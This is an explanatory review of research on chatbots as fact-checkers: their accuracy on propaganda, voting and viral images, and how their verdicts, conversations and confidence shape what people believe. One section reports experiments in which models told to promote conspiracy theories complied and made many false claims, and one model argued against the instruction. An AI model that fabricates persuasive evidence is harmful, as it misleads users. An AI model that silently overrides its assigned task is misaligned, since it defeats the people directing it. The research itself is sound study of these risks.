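NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots about each false story twice, once neutrally and once as if it were true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, outlets aligned with the Kremlin blamed Ukraine, so one question asked why Ukraine had bombed it. All six chatbots rejected the premise. An answer counted as a debunking only if its opening, analysis and conclusion were all correct. Meta AI's answer about a story that Ukrainian soldiers were staying in France illegally didn't meet this standard. It attributed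 the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and didn't mention the lack of official confirmation until the sixth paragraph.

The chatbots also left false stories unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did, even though NPR's scoring was lenient toward search results. NPR counted a page of results as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood. A page with one accurate link among several false ones passed, although a user might never click on the accurate one.

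AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than both chatbots and ordinary results. Google's summaries debunked most of the false stories, Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the 30 questions, so its result is based on very few answers. Google objected that such questions are rare, and that many of the answers NPR counted as failures gave useful context and links.

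Every story in this test was false, so the results can't show whether the chatbots would also have rejected surprising but true stories.

Full Fact's trial produced many more worrying examples. ChatGPT, Grok and two Gemini models said a fake picture of Earth from the Artemis II mission was real. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Flash also accepted a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant. Models made the opposite mistake too. Gemini 3.1 Pro said that genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates, posted with a false caption, was AI-generated.

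These examples show that several widely used models can make the same mistake, but without the total number of answers, they can't show how often chatbots are wrong about new claims. Three Gemini models and ChatGPT all said that a video of a September 2025 march showed one from May 2026. In other cases the models disagreed and were all wrong. Grok and ChatGPT said that a video of a fire in Glasgow showed Tel Aviv, while Gemini 2.5 Pro said the video was old. Disagreement is therefore a good reason to check further, but agreement doesn't guarantee that the models are right, perhaps because they often learn from the same data and find the same web pages.

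The age of the claims probably explains much of the difference between these two tests. NewsGuard had already fact-checked every story it gave NPR, so there was usually something for a chatbot to find. Full Fact asked many of its questions before publishing its articles. It still lists six mistakes that chatbots made after the articles appeared, five of which repeated earlier ones. Most of these involved pictures or videos. A model can search for the words of a written claim, but to find an article about a picture it first has to work out what the picture shows.

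### Questions about voting

Questions about voting have official answers, and the difficulty is usually in finding the one that applies to a particular voter and election rather than in seeing through propaganda. States United's *AI and Elections* explains that registration deadlines, postal voting procedures and polling places differ between states and thousands of local jurisdictions, and change from one election to the next. A page that was accurate in 2024 can therefore mislead a voter in 2026.

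ISD found that 6% of answers were outdated and 6% were inaccurate, and it concluded that these 12% could seriously mislead people and affect their ability to vote. Another 16% were accurate but incomplete or unclear, for example because they left out something important, such as a deadline. ISD set a stricter standard than the propaganda test, where a chatbot only had to reject a falsehood.

In ISD's test, 89% of GPT-5.5's answers were accurate and complete, compared with 84% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 61% for Muse Spark, which twice gave the wrong date for Election Day.

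Giving models a reliable source could prevent many of these errors. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (October 2026) announced that ChatGPT now used voting information from Democracy Works, an organisation that compiles it with state and local officials and monitors changes. This is possible for voting because officials set and publish the rules, but not for a rumour that has only just started.

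### Weighing sources

Web access gives a model newer information but also exposes it to newer falsehoods. NewsGuard tests ten leading chatbots on false claims circulating online. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that the share of answers repeating such claims doubled between August 2024 and August 2025, as chatbots gained web access and stopped declining to answer. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, that share rose from 18% to 35%, while the share of questions chatbots declined fell from 31% to zero.

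These figures overstate how much the chatbots got worse, because they also debunked more claims. If every answer either repeated a claim, debunked it or declined to respond, debunking rose from 51% to 65%. In 2024, the chatbots answered 69% of the questions and repeated false claims in 18%, which is about 26% of the questions they answered. In 2025, that error rate was 35%. If they had answered every question in 2024 with the same error rate, the share of claims they repeated would have been 26% instead of 18%, so the end of refusals may account for about half of the increase. The rest may be because web search made answers worse, or because the chatbots had previously declined the hardest questions.

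In *AI and Data Voids*, McKenzie Sadeghi of NewsGuard (2025) argues that one reason search can mislead models is that propaganda exploits gaps in online information. If hardly any reliable outlet has written about a subject, even a small network of propaganda sites can supply most of the search results. A working paper by Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, supports this argument. According to NPR, it found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

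In NPR's test, sites aligned with a foreign state appeared in Claude's answers more often when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. The sites may have misled Claude, or reliable reports on those stories may have been scarcer, which would have made the stories harder to debunk and left Claude with little else to cite.

Models can also judge sources well. When the researchers asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT warned that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and related accounts. But Meta AI's answer about Ukrainian soldiers relied on the reputation of *Le Point*, when pro-Russian sites had spread a video falsely presented as the magazine's. A model has to check that a trusted source published something before treating the source's reputation as evidence.

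Citations don't guarantee that an answer is accurate. NPR cites research from Washington University in St. Louis in which the sources behind Google's AI summaries didn't support about one in nine of their factual claims. Most of the unsupported claims had no citation. According to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, found that they often gave biased or inaccurate information with misleading confidence. It also reported that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain hidden errors.

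Almost 99% of the news sources that the GPT models cited in DeVerna's study had good reliability ratings from NewsGuard, but their audiences leaned to the left. This remained true when the researchers left out PolitiFact. They measured political leaning by whether Democrats or Republicans had shared a site more on Twitter, which reflects a site's readership more than the accuracy of its articles. Still, a conservative user may reject a correct verdict if most of the sources cited have left-leaning audiences.

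The language of a question also affects what a model draws on. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government when asked in Chinese than in English. The researchers found similar patterns for other countries with little press freedom. NPR tested its own questions only in English, so its reassuring results may not hold for people who ask in other languages.

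### Giving a verdict

A model that lacks good evidence should say so, but models differ greatly in how often they do. *Scaling Truth* (Qazi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models without web access on 5,000 claims in 47 languages, which 174 fact-checking organisations had rated. The researchers asked simple questions, such as "Is this true?", in the claim's language, and also tried more detailed instructions in English, written as if for a professional fact-checker.

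They separated accuracy from decisiveness:

certainty rate = claims with a definite verdict / all claims

selective accuracy = correct definite verdicts / all definite verdicts

The larger models gave fewer verdicts but were right more often. GPT-4o's selective accuracy reached 89%, and its certainty rate could fall below 40%. Llama-2-7B, a small open model, had a certainty rate of up to 88% and a selective accuracy of about 60%. The reasoning model o1-preview combined a certainty rate of 72% with a selective accuracy of 84%. Out of 100 claims, this would give roughly:

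| Model | Right | Wrong | No definite verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 53 | 35 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 36 | 4 | 60 |
| o1-preview | 60 | 12 | 28 |

The first two rows are only illustrations, because their figures may come from different versions of the question. They show how a small model can give more correct verdicts than a large one and still be a much worse fact-checker. Llama-2-7B's verdicts are also hardly informative, because about 59% of the claims were false and always answering "false" would have been right about as often.

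Qazi and colleagues compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overestimate themselves. The comparison is rather loose, because they measured confidence by how often a model gave an unqualified verdict, and an answer such as "probably false" didn't count. A model trained to phrase things carefully would seem less confident even if it was just as sure. A better test would record the model's confidence in each answer and compare it with how often the answers are right.

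At late-2024 prices, checking 1,000 claims cost $88.75 with o1-preview, $2.22 with GPT-4o and less than ten cents with Llama-2-7B. A small fact-checking organisation might choose the cheapest model and get confident errors. All nine models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. An organisation comparing models should still count wrong verdicts separately from missing ones.

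Accuracy also varied with language and region. The models gave definite verdicts less often in Portuguese, Hindi and Spanish than in English, and their verdicts in Portuguese and Hindi were right up to 4.3% less often. The regional differences were larger. On equal sets of 1,000 claims from richer and poorer parts of the world, the selective accuracy of five models was 6 to 12% lower for the poorer regions. GPT-4o's was 3.9% lower, a difference that was not statistically significant. The larger models mostly responded to unfamiliar claims by giving 22 to 28% fewer verdicts, which avoids some errors but leaves users in those regions with less help.

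The models in DeVerna's study also often rated claims when the database search had failed to find the right article, although their instructions told them to answer "Not enough information" if the summaries weren't relevant. These errors were rare in that test because the search succeeded for about 97% of claims. They would be much more common with breaking news, when the right article may not exist yet.

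### Replies and notes on social platforms

Chatbots now get some of their hardest questions through social media. Qazi and colleagues note that "Hey @Grok, is this true?" has become a common reply to posts on X. Grok answers in public, so everyone who reads the thread can see its mistakes. The Star's *Hey chatbot, is this true?* (2025) reports that users who asked chatbots to verify posts during the four-day conflict between India and Pakistan in 2025 often encountered more falsehoods. Full Fact's *Fact check* found that AI summaries in Google Lens, which lets people search with a picture, gave false or misleading information about stills from videos that supposedly showed the same conflict, the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, and an Air India crash.

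People ask Grok about breaking news when there are few reliable reports and the evidence is often a short video. Full Fact saw chatbots fail in these conditions, so NPR's finding that chatbots debunk most propaganda is weak evidence that Grok's replies about breaking news are reliable.

Platforms also let users add notes that correct misleading posts, as in Meta's Community Notes. Qazi and colleagues warn that contributors may rely on language models to write these notes, which would spread the models' errors in a form that looks like independent human checking. Other users rate notes before they appear, a safeguard that a chatbot's reply lacks, but this works less well if the raters ask similar chatbots whether the note is right.

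AI could also improve notes. DeVerna and colleagues mention *Supernotes* (De and colleagues, 2025) as one attempt to use AI in crowd-sourced fact-checking to help users agree. A good test of AI-written notes would measure their accuracy separately from their popularity, because people with different politics can agree on a note that is wrong. It would also measure speed, since a correct note has little effect if most people have already seen the post.

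### What counts as the right answer

Most of these tests treat the verdicts of professional fact-checkers as the truth. DeVerna and colleagues more carefully describe their task as reproducing the labels that fact-checkers assign. A model would lose points for correcting a mistaken PolitiFact rating. Experts can also reasonably disagree about whether a claim that leaves something out is Half true or Mostly false.

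The three middle labels made up 45% of the PolitiFact claims. Fact-checking organisations also use different intermediate labels, such as "misleading" or "lacks context", which are hard to compare. Qazi and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping only claims with clear true or false ratings, which removed about 43% of the roughly 240,000 distinct claims they had collected. Their accuracy figures therefore cover only the easier part of a fact-checker's work.

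About 91% of the remaining claims were false, a skew typical of fact-checking archives. Qazi and colleagues partly corrected this by choosing more true claims for their final set, but a test on the unadjusted archive would inflate the score of any model that tends to label claims false. Suppose a model correctly rejects 90% of false claims but accepts only 60% of true ones. It would be right about 87% of the time on the archive. If 95% of the claims people asked about were true, it would be right only about 62% of the time, and nearly all of its mistakes would be true claims that it labeled false.

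## How do AI answers change what people believe?

When a chatbot labels a news story true or false, people's beliefs usually shift towards its verdict, whether or not it is right. AI fact-checks can therefore inform or mislead people, depending on how accurate they are. But people don't follow every verdict. In one large experiment, a chatbot identified nearly every false headline, yet readers became no better at telling true headlines from false ones. In another, people's judgments differed most from an AI lie detector's when its verdicts were most certain.

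### A fact-checker that didn't help

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political headlines, half of them true. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. The researchers expected AI fact-checks to help, and registered their predictions and analysis plan in advance.

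To make these fact-checks, they told ChatGPT 3.5 what each headline claimed and asked whether it was likely to be true. One group saw ChatGPT's answer below every headline, and another could click a button to see it. A third group saw fact-checks by people, and a control group saw only the headlines. Compared with the control group, discernment (the gap between true and false headlines in the share believed, or the share people would pass on) changed by the following number of percentage points:

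| Fact-checks | Discernment in belief | Discernment in sharing |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, always visible | −4.5 | −0.4 |
| ChatGPT, visible on request | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| By people | +18.1 | +9.0 |

None of the changes with ChatGPT was statistically significant. When the answers were always visible, the results for belief were compatible with anything from a 10-point loss to a 1-point gain.

ChatGPT's mistakes explain much of this. It called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. But it called only three of the 20 true headlines true, called four false and was unsure about the other 13. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reused the data, puts ChatGPT's accuracy at 52% if "unsure" counts as wrong.

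Participants who saw these answers were 12.8 points less likely than the control group to believe the four mislabelled true headlines, and 9.1 points more likely to believe the two false ones that received unsure answers. ChatGPT's unsure answers often described a claim as possible, which a reader could take as mild support. The changes in belief on these six headlines lowered average discernment across the whole set by about 3.5 points, which was most of the total fall. The exact size of these effects is uncertain because they come from very few headlines.

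Human fact-checks helped mainly by raising belief in true headlines, by 15.6 points, and hardly changed belief in false ones. ChatGPT was accurate on the false headlines, where even good fact-checks made little difference, but poor on the true ones, where they helped.

This comparison doesn't show that people trust other people more than AI. The human fact-checks opened with a clear, correct verdict and commented on the publisher's reputation, whereas ChatGPT was often wrong or vague. DeVerna and colleagues also added the human fact-checks a year after collecting the other data, at the request of reviewers, and some of the headlines may have been better known by then.

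In everyday life, people choose whether to ask a chatbot. When ChatGPT had correctly identified a headline as false, participants who clicked the button to see its answer were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than those who had the button but didn't click it. The answers probably didn't cause this difference. People may have checked the headlines they were already inclined to believe, and then kept believing them. If so, the people who most need a correction do ask ChatGPT, but often disregard its answer.

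### The same test with a newer chatbot

ChatGPT 3.5 is now very old, and it gave these answers in 2023 without searching the web. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, ran a later test with GPT-5.1 and live web search. In two experiments with 705 Americans, each participant rated how much they trusted eight political headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each one with a chatbot, and rated it again. The chatbot began its answers with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable". Average trust changed as follows:

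| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

When a headline was true, a chatbot's wrong verdict misled people about as much as a correct one helped them. The chatbots helped overall because they labelled 80 to 91% of the headlines correctly, depending on the version and the kind of headline.

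Better accuracy probably isn't the only reason why these results differ from DeVerna's. Suppose each of ChatGPT's 2023 verdicts had shifted trust as much as the same kind of verdict did in the first 2026 experiment. With 15% of true headlines called true, 20% called false and 65% left uncertain, trust in true headlines would have changed by

(0.15 × 0.93) − (0.20 × 0.96) − (0.65 × 0.63) = −0.46

The same calculation for false headlines gives −0.75. Trust in false headlines would have fallen further than trust in true ones, so discernment should still have improved a little.

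Differences in set-up may account for the rest. DeVerna's participants saw a fixed paragraph and answered yes or no. The 2026 participants had to converse with a chatbot, could ask it for more detail, and then rated a headline they had already rated. Being asked twice may have prompted some to show that they had listened. No group gave a second rating without using a chatbot, so the table may overstate the effect.

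He and colleagues also varied the chatbots' politics. They told one chatbot to reflect left-leaning principles and had it draw on left-leaning news outlets, and the other was its right-leaning counterpart. In the first experiment, every participant used both. In the second, participants could choose, and 89% of liberals and 64% of conservatives picked the chatbot that matched their politics.

Participants' trust in a headline moved towards the chatbot's verdict even when the two were on opposite political sides. The chatbot's perceived politics mattered mainly for true headlines that didn't suit the participant's politics. A correct "True" verdict raised trust in these headlines less when the participant saw the chatbot as politically distant. For false headlines, the chatbot's perceived politics had no clear effect.

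Both chatbots had to cite fact-checking sites such as Snopes where possible, and both were usually right. The experiments therefore show that people will accept a mostly accurate fact-checker from the other political side. They are weaker evidence of how people would respond to a chatbot that slants its verdicts to favor a party.

A person's existing views may still affect how convincing an answer seems. Wang (2026), in *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, asked American adults to check claims about the climate with ChatGPT. Those who already accepted the scientific consensus tended to give higher credibility ratings. This is compatible with the main results, because someone can find an answer unconvincing and still shift slightly towards it.

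### When the AI calls someone a liar

An AI that judges a speaker's honesty may accuse someone the user has to face, which a verdict on a headline seldom does. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) tested how people respond to such judgments in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*. Setionago (2026) describes the experiment in *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors*. The 373 participants each read ten short statements about experiences such as a hospital stay or a car accident. An AI's verdict appeared on a sliding scale from deceptive to truthful, with more confident verdicts nearer the ends, and participants then marked their own verdict on the same scale. The researchers told some participants that the AI was 89% accurate and others that it was 54% accurate.

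People followed the more accurate AI more closely, but not closely enough to match its accuracy. That AI alone was right about 90% of the time, while people who used it were right 76% of the time. People who used the less accurate AI were right 57% of the time, compared with 54% for that AI alone. The more confident the AI was, the further people moved away from its verdict, especially when the verdict was that someone was lying.

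Part of this pattern could come from averaging. Suppose a participant's own rating is 60 on a scale from 0 (certainly lying) to 100 (certainly honest), and he always settles halfway between that and the AI's rating. An AI rating of 40 moves him to 50, a shift of 10 points. A rating of 5 moves him to 32.5, a shift of 27.5, and a rating of 95 moves him to 77.5, a shift of 17.5. He moves further when the AI's verdict is confident, and furthest when it is a confident accusation, only because he starts with a mild truth bias and gives the AI's rating half the weight.

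This kind of averaging wouldn't fully explain the loss of accuracy, because this participant still agrees with the AI whenever it is confident. A fall from 90% to 76% means that people reversed at least 14 correct verdicts in every 100 statements. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people overestimate how well humans detect lies and are reluctant to accuse someone falsely. They also mention truth-default theory, though truth bias is the more likely influence in a task that asks about honesty.

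Participants had nothing to gain from being right, and the people they judged faced no consequences. In a real investigation, people could be both more cautious about accusing someone and more eager to catch a liar. The lie detector gave only a position on a scale, while the fact-checking chatbots gave reasons, cited sources and answered questions. That may be why people followed the chatbots more readily, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

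### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

AI seems to be persuasive about conspiracy theories because it gives reasons and evidence. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo summarised the theory in a sentence, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Some then exchanged three rounds of messages with the model, which had instructions to change their minds by answering their particular evidence. A control group discussed an unrelated topic with it.

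The conversations took about eight minutes on average. Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment, and 12.3 points more in the second. In the first experiment, 27% of the believers ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. Even participants who called the theory extremely important to their outlook lowered their belief by about six points.

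The effect also lasted unusually long. When the researchers contacted participants from the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, belief had not risen again. By contrast, the effects of the short posts that Hoes and colleagues tested disappeared within a week. People may remember a conversation longer when it answers their own reasons, although the two studies also dealt with very different claims.

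The published figures contained errors. In a 2026 warning in *Science*, the journal that published the study, Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern* explains that the authors had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding mistake had added stray rows to the public data. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026, with 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and belief still fell by about 20%. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

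Later experiments suggest that the content of the conversation matters more than who seems to deliver it. *Just the facts* varied the conversations in eight ways with 1,297 people, and the effect persisted under most of the changes. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, with 955 people, found that the conversations also reduced these beliefs when participants thought the AI was a human.

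If an AI persuades people through facts, it should be much less persuasive when few facts are known. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested this within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Conversations with an AI lowered belief in conspiracy theories about each event by about seven points, roughly half the effect for older theories. A written list of the known facts lowered it by only about one point. After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the model relied less on evidence and more on advising people to wait for it.

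It is less clear whether such conversations make people more careful about the next rumour. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, people who had talked to the model had about half the odds of thinking that the truth about a second attempt would stay hidden. After the Kirk experiment, the conversations had no detectable effect on conspiracy beliefs about a later church shooting, though participants scored about three points lower on general conspiracy beliefs. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a small study of 67 people, found that talking to an AI about news items lowered belief in false ones but built no lasting skill at spotting them.

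### Talking people into them

A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of GPT-4 Turbo's claims in the 2024 study true and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. The participants were therefore right to be persuaded, but they might have been just as easy to persuade with invented evidence. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each named a conspiracy theory they felt uncertain about, and a model then argued either for it or against it. About nine in ten of these theories were false. Average belief, again from 0 to 100, changed as follows:

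| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, the models were about as good at spreading false beliefs as at correcting them. Standard GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, so its safeguards rarely stopped it. GPT-5.2 instead argued against the theory in most of the conversations where it was told to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points. The models from the other three companies in the table complied in 88 to 97% of cases, and 41 to 89% of the claims they made for the theories were false.

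These results show what models can do when told to mislead, and in the last three rows the models were also explicitly allowed to invent evidence. They don't show that ordinary chatbots spread conspiracy theories unprompted. The participants were also undecided, so the claims already seemed possible to them. This is compatible with Mercier's view that people judge a message by its plausibility. But judging plausibility offers little protection when a fluent chatbot makes about a dozen relevant factual claims in one conversation and the listener can't check them.

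Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds and hardly affected its ability to refute them. In 15% of these conversations it didn't advocate the theory at all, and often argued against it instead. When it did advocate the theory, it could still mislead people by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context, so a fact-checker checking each sentence might find nothing wrong.

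Truth had some other advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. After a second conversation corrected the false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. But this correction came immediately, and someone misled outside an experiment may never receive one.

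People were also more cautious about what they would post. In the experiment with the four newest models, the proportion who would publicly share a post supporting the theory fell by 24 points after a conversation arguing against it. After a conversation arguing for it, the proportion rose by only four to nine points with Claude, Gemini and Grok, and none of these increases was statistically significant. The posts were mock-ups, but the results suggest that people may privately accept a claim they wouldn't risk repeating in public.

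Participants who trusted AI more were easier to move in either direction, so greater trust helps only if the AI is usually right.

### When two defaults compound

A chatbot can strengthen a false belief without being instructed to mislead. Suppose a user wrongly believes that a museum's director resigned and asks why. The chatbot gives plausible reasons without judging whether she resigned. Nothing in the answer prompts the user to doubt the resignation, so the user also accepts the answer without question, and may even take the lack of any objection as confirmation.

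The numbers in this example are invented. Of 1,000 users who ask such a question, suppose the model corrects 60%, and 70% of those it corrects accept the correction. Of the 400 it doesn't correct, suppose 30% leave surer of the false assumption than they were before. Then

1,000 × 60% × 70% = 420 users drop the assumption

1,000 × 40% × 30% = 120 users leave surer of it

The other 460 leave with roughly the belief they brought. Changing the rates shows what difference a better model or more trusting users would make:

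| Invented case | Model corrects | Users accept a correction | Uncorrected users become surer | Drop the assumption | Leave surer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 70% | 30% | 420 | 120 |
| Better model | 80% | 70% | 30% | 560 | 60 |
| More trusting users | 60% | 90% | 50% | 540 | 200 |

The better model helps more users and harms half as many. More trust increases both the number helped and the number harmed, because users who are readier to accept corrections are also likely to be readier to accept uncorrected answers.

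The process could repeat, because a more confident user may word her next question more firmly, and tests of models show that firm wording makes a correction less likely. But a model that accepts an assumption mentioned in passing may still reject it when the user states it as a direct claim. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a test in which a user kept restating one falsehood, and seven models affirmed it in only 0.08 to 12.3% of their responses, depending on the model. However, if its example of a five-sided square is typical, the falsehoods in this test were much easier to recognise than a false claim that someone had resigned.

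Researchers have measured how often models leave false assumptions uncorrected, but mostly with questions that researchers or models wrote. They have also measured how explicit verdicts, including wrong ones, and arguments change people's beliefs. These experiments give a rough idea of how many users would accept a clear correction, though a brief correction in the middle of a long answer may have less effect.

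We can only infer from these experiments that people become surer of a misconception when an answer leaves it uncorrected. The closest evidence is that a chatbot's mistaken "True" raised trust in false headlines by 0.27 to 0.45 points, and that people rate statements as truer after seeing them again. An answer that takes a claim for granted might have a weaker effect because it doesn't argue for the claim, or a stronger one because it gives the reader no reason to start judging. To find out, researchers could give people with the same misconception either an answer that corrects it or one that doesn't, and compare their beliefs afterwards. They would have to avoid asking about the misconception just beforehand, since the question itself could end the truth default.

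## How can one tell whether people trust an AI too much or too little?

Whether people trust an AI too much or too little depends on which of its answers they accept, not just how many. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and a user accepts 80 of the 100 at random. Her acceptance rate matches the chatbot's accuracy, but she probably accepted about 16 wrong answers and refused about 16 right ones. Researchers call accepting wrong answers over-reliance and refusing right ones under-reliance.

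| User | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers refused | Wrong answers refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts 80 at random | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Accepts 80 with some skill | 72 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Accepts only right answers | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, give a formula for users who can't tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones. For yes-or-no questions, where refusing a wrong answer means choosing the right one,

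final accuracy = (share accepted × AI's accuracy) + (share refused × AI's error rate)

The random user gets (0.8 × 80%) + (0.2 × 20%) = 68% of her answers right. She would get 80% by accepting everything, so refusing answers lowers her score unless she has some ability to spot mistakes. The user with some skill gets 84%. But even a perfect judge of answers would do worse than the AI alone if she accepted fewer than 60 of the 100, because she would have to refuse too many right ones.

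### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude towards an AI, while reliance is what people do with its advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, note that someone may distrust a bank adviser and still decide that following the advice is the best option. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), four of the people who used a chatbot that gave bad computer security advice rated their trust in it very low but followed its advice anyway. One created an insecure password, and another opened two firewall ports.

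Trust ratings are also a poor measure of whether people can spot mistakes. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people rated their trust in a chatbot's answers before learning which were right. They trusted right answers more than wrong ones by only 0.08 standard deviations, less than the typical difference between liars and truth-tellers on a single behavioural cue. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that trust ratings don't show whether people rely on an AI appropriately. For instance, a person may trust a system highly just because it agrees with her.

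### Answering twice

Researchers therefore look at what people do when an AI disagrees with them. In 20 of the 22 experiments, participants answered a question, saw the AI's advice and then answered again. If the question has two possible answers and the AI disagrees with the first one, there are four possible outcomes:

| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Switches to correct advice |
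| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Resists wrong advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

Schemmer and colleagues turn these into two rates:

rate of switching to correct advice = switches to correct advice / cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

rate of resisting wrong advice = cases of resisting wrong advice / cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

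To tell whether people trust an AI too much or too little, we need to measure both how often they accept its correct advice and how often they reject its wrong advice. A person who always follows the AI accepts all the correct advice, and a person who never changes her mind rejects all the wrong advice, so either rate alone can be perfect even when someone's trust is misplaced.

In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI advising them was normally 86% accurate, but the researchers chose the 16 reviews so that it was right about exactly half. Participants who saw only its verdict switched to correct advice 29.6% of the time and gave in to wrong advice 28.1% of the time. Because these rates are so close, the results show that participants were reluctant to change their answers and had almost no ability to tell good advice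 from bad. Schemmer and colleagues instead take the fact that participants resisted wrong advice 71.9% of the time as a sign that they could recognise it.

Another group also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI. They switched to correct advice 38.9% of the time and to wrong advice 30.6% of the time, so they may have had a little more discernment.

This design fits chatbots imperfectly. People often ask a chatbot because they have no answer of their own, and Schoeffer and colleagues warn that giving a first answer may make people cling to it. The two rates also leave out all cases where the AI agrees with the person's first answer, since nobody can tell whether the advice influenced them. This excludes cases where a chatbot goes along with a user's false assumption. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) adds that a language model's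 answer can be partly right or a matter of opinion, so "accept" and "refuse" don't always apply.

### Confidence and accuracy

Users could choose which answers to accept more easily if the AI told them how likely each one was to be right. This helps only if the stated confidence is accurate. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence. To measure how far a model falls short of this, researchers group its answers by confidence and compare each group's confidence with its accuracy. Here is an invented example with 100 answers:

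| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 15 | 75% | 15 points |
| 80% | 40 | 32 | 80% | 0 points |
| 95% | 40 | 34 | 85% | 10 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

calibration error = (0.2 × 15) + (0.4 × 0) + (0.4 × 10) = 7 points

The model is too unsure of some answers and too sure of others, but the averages don't show this because the errors nearly cancel out. Its average confidence is 82% and its overall accuracy is 81%.

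A low calibration error doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence is useful. A model that is right 81% of the time would have zero calibration error if it reported 81% confidence in every answer, but users couldn't tell which answers to doubt. Researchers therefore also calculate the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. This measure, called the AUC, is 0.5 if confidence is assigned at random and 1 if every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

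### What readers infer from a model's wording

Chatbots seldom show a confidence figure, so people have to judge from the text how likely an answer is to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared readers' judgments with the models' internal confidence, which is the probability each model computed for its answer. In the main experiments, 301 Americans each read answers to 40 questions, with the model's explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

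| Model | AUC of the model's internal confidence | AUC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal states therefore contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but very little of it reached the readers. Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy, perhaps partly because of the choice of questions. The researchers included unusually many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right only 50 to 63% of the time. Someone who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would therefore look too trusting. The choice of questions doesn't explain the low AUC as easily.

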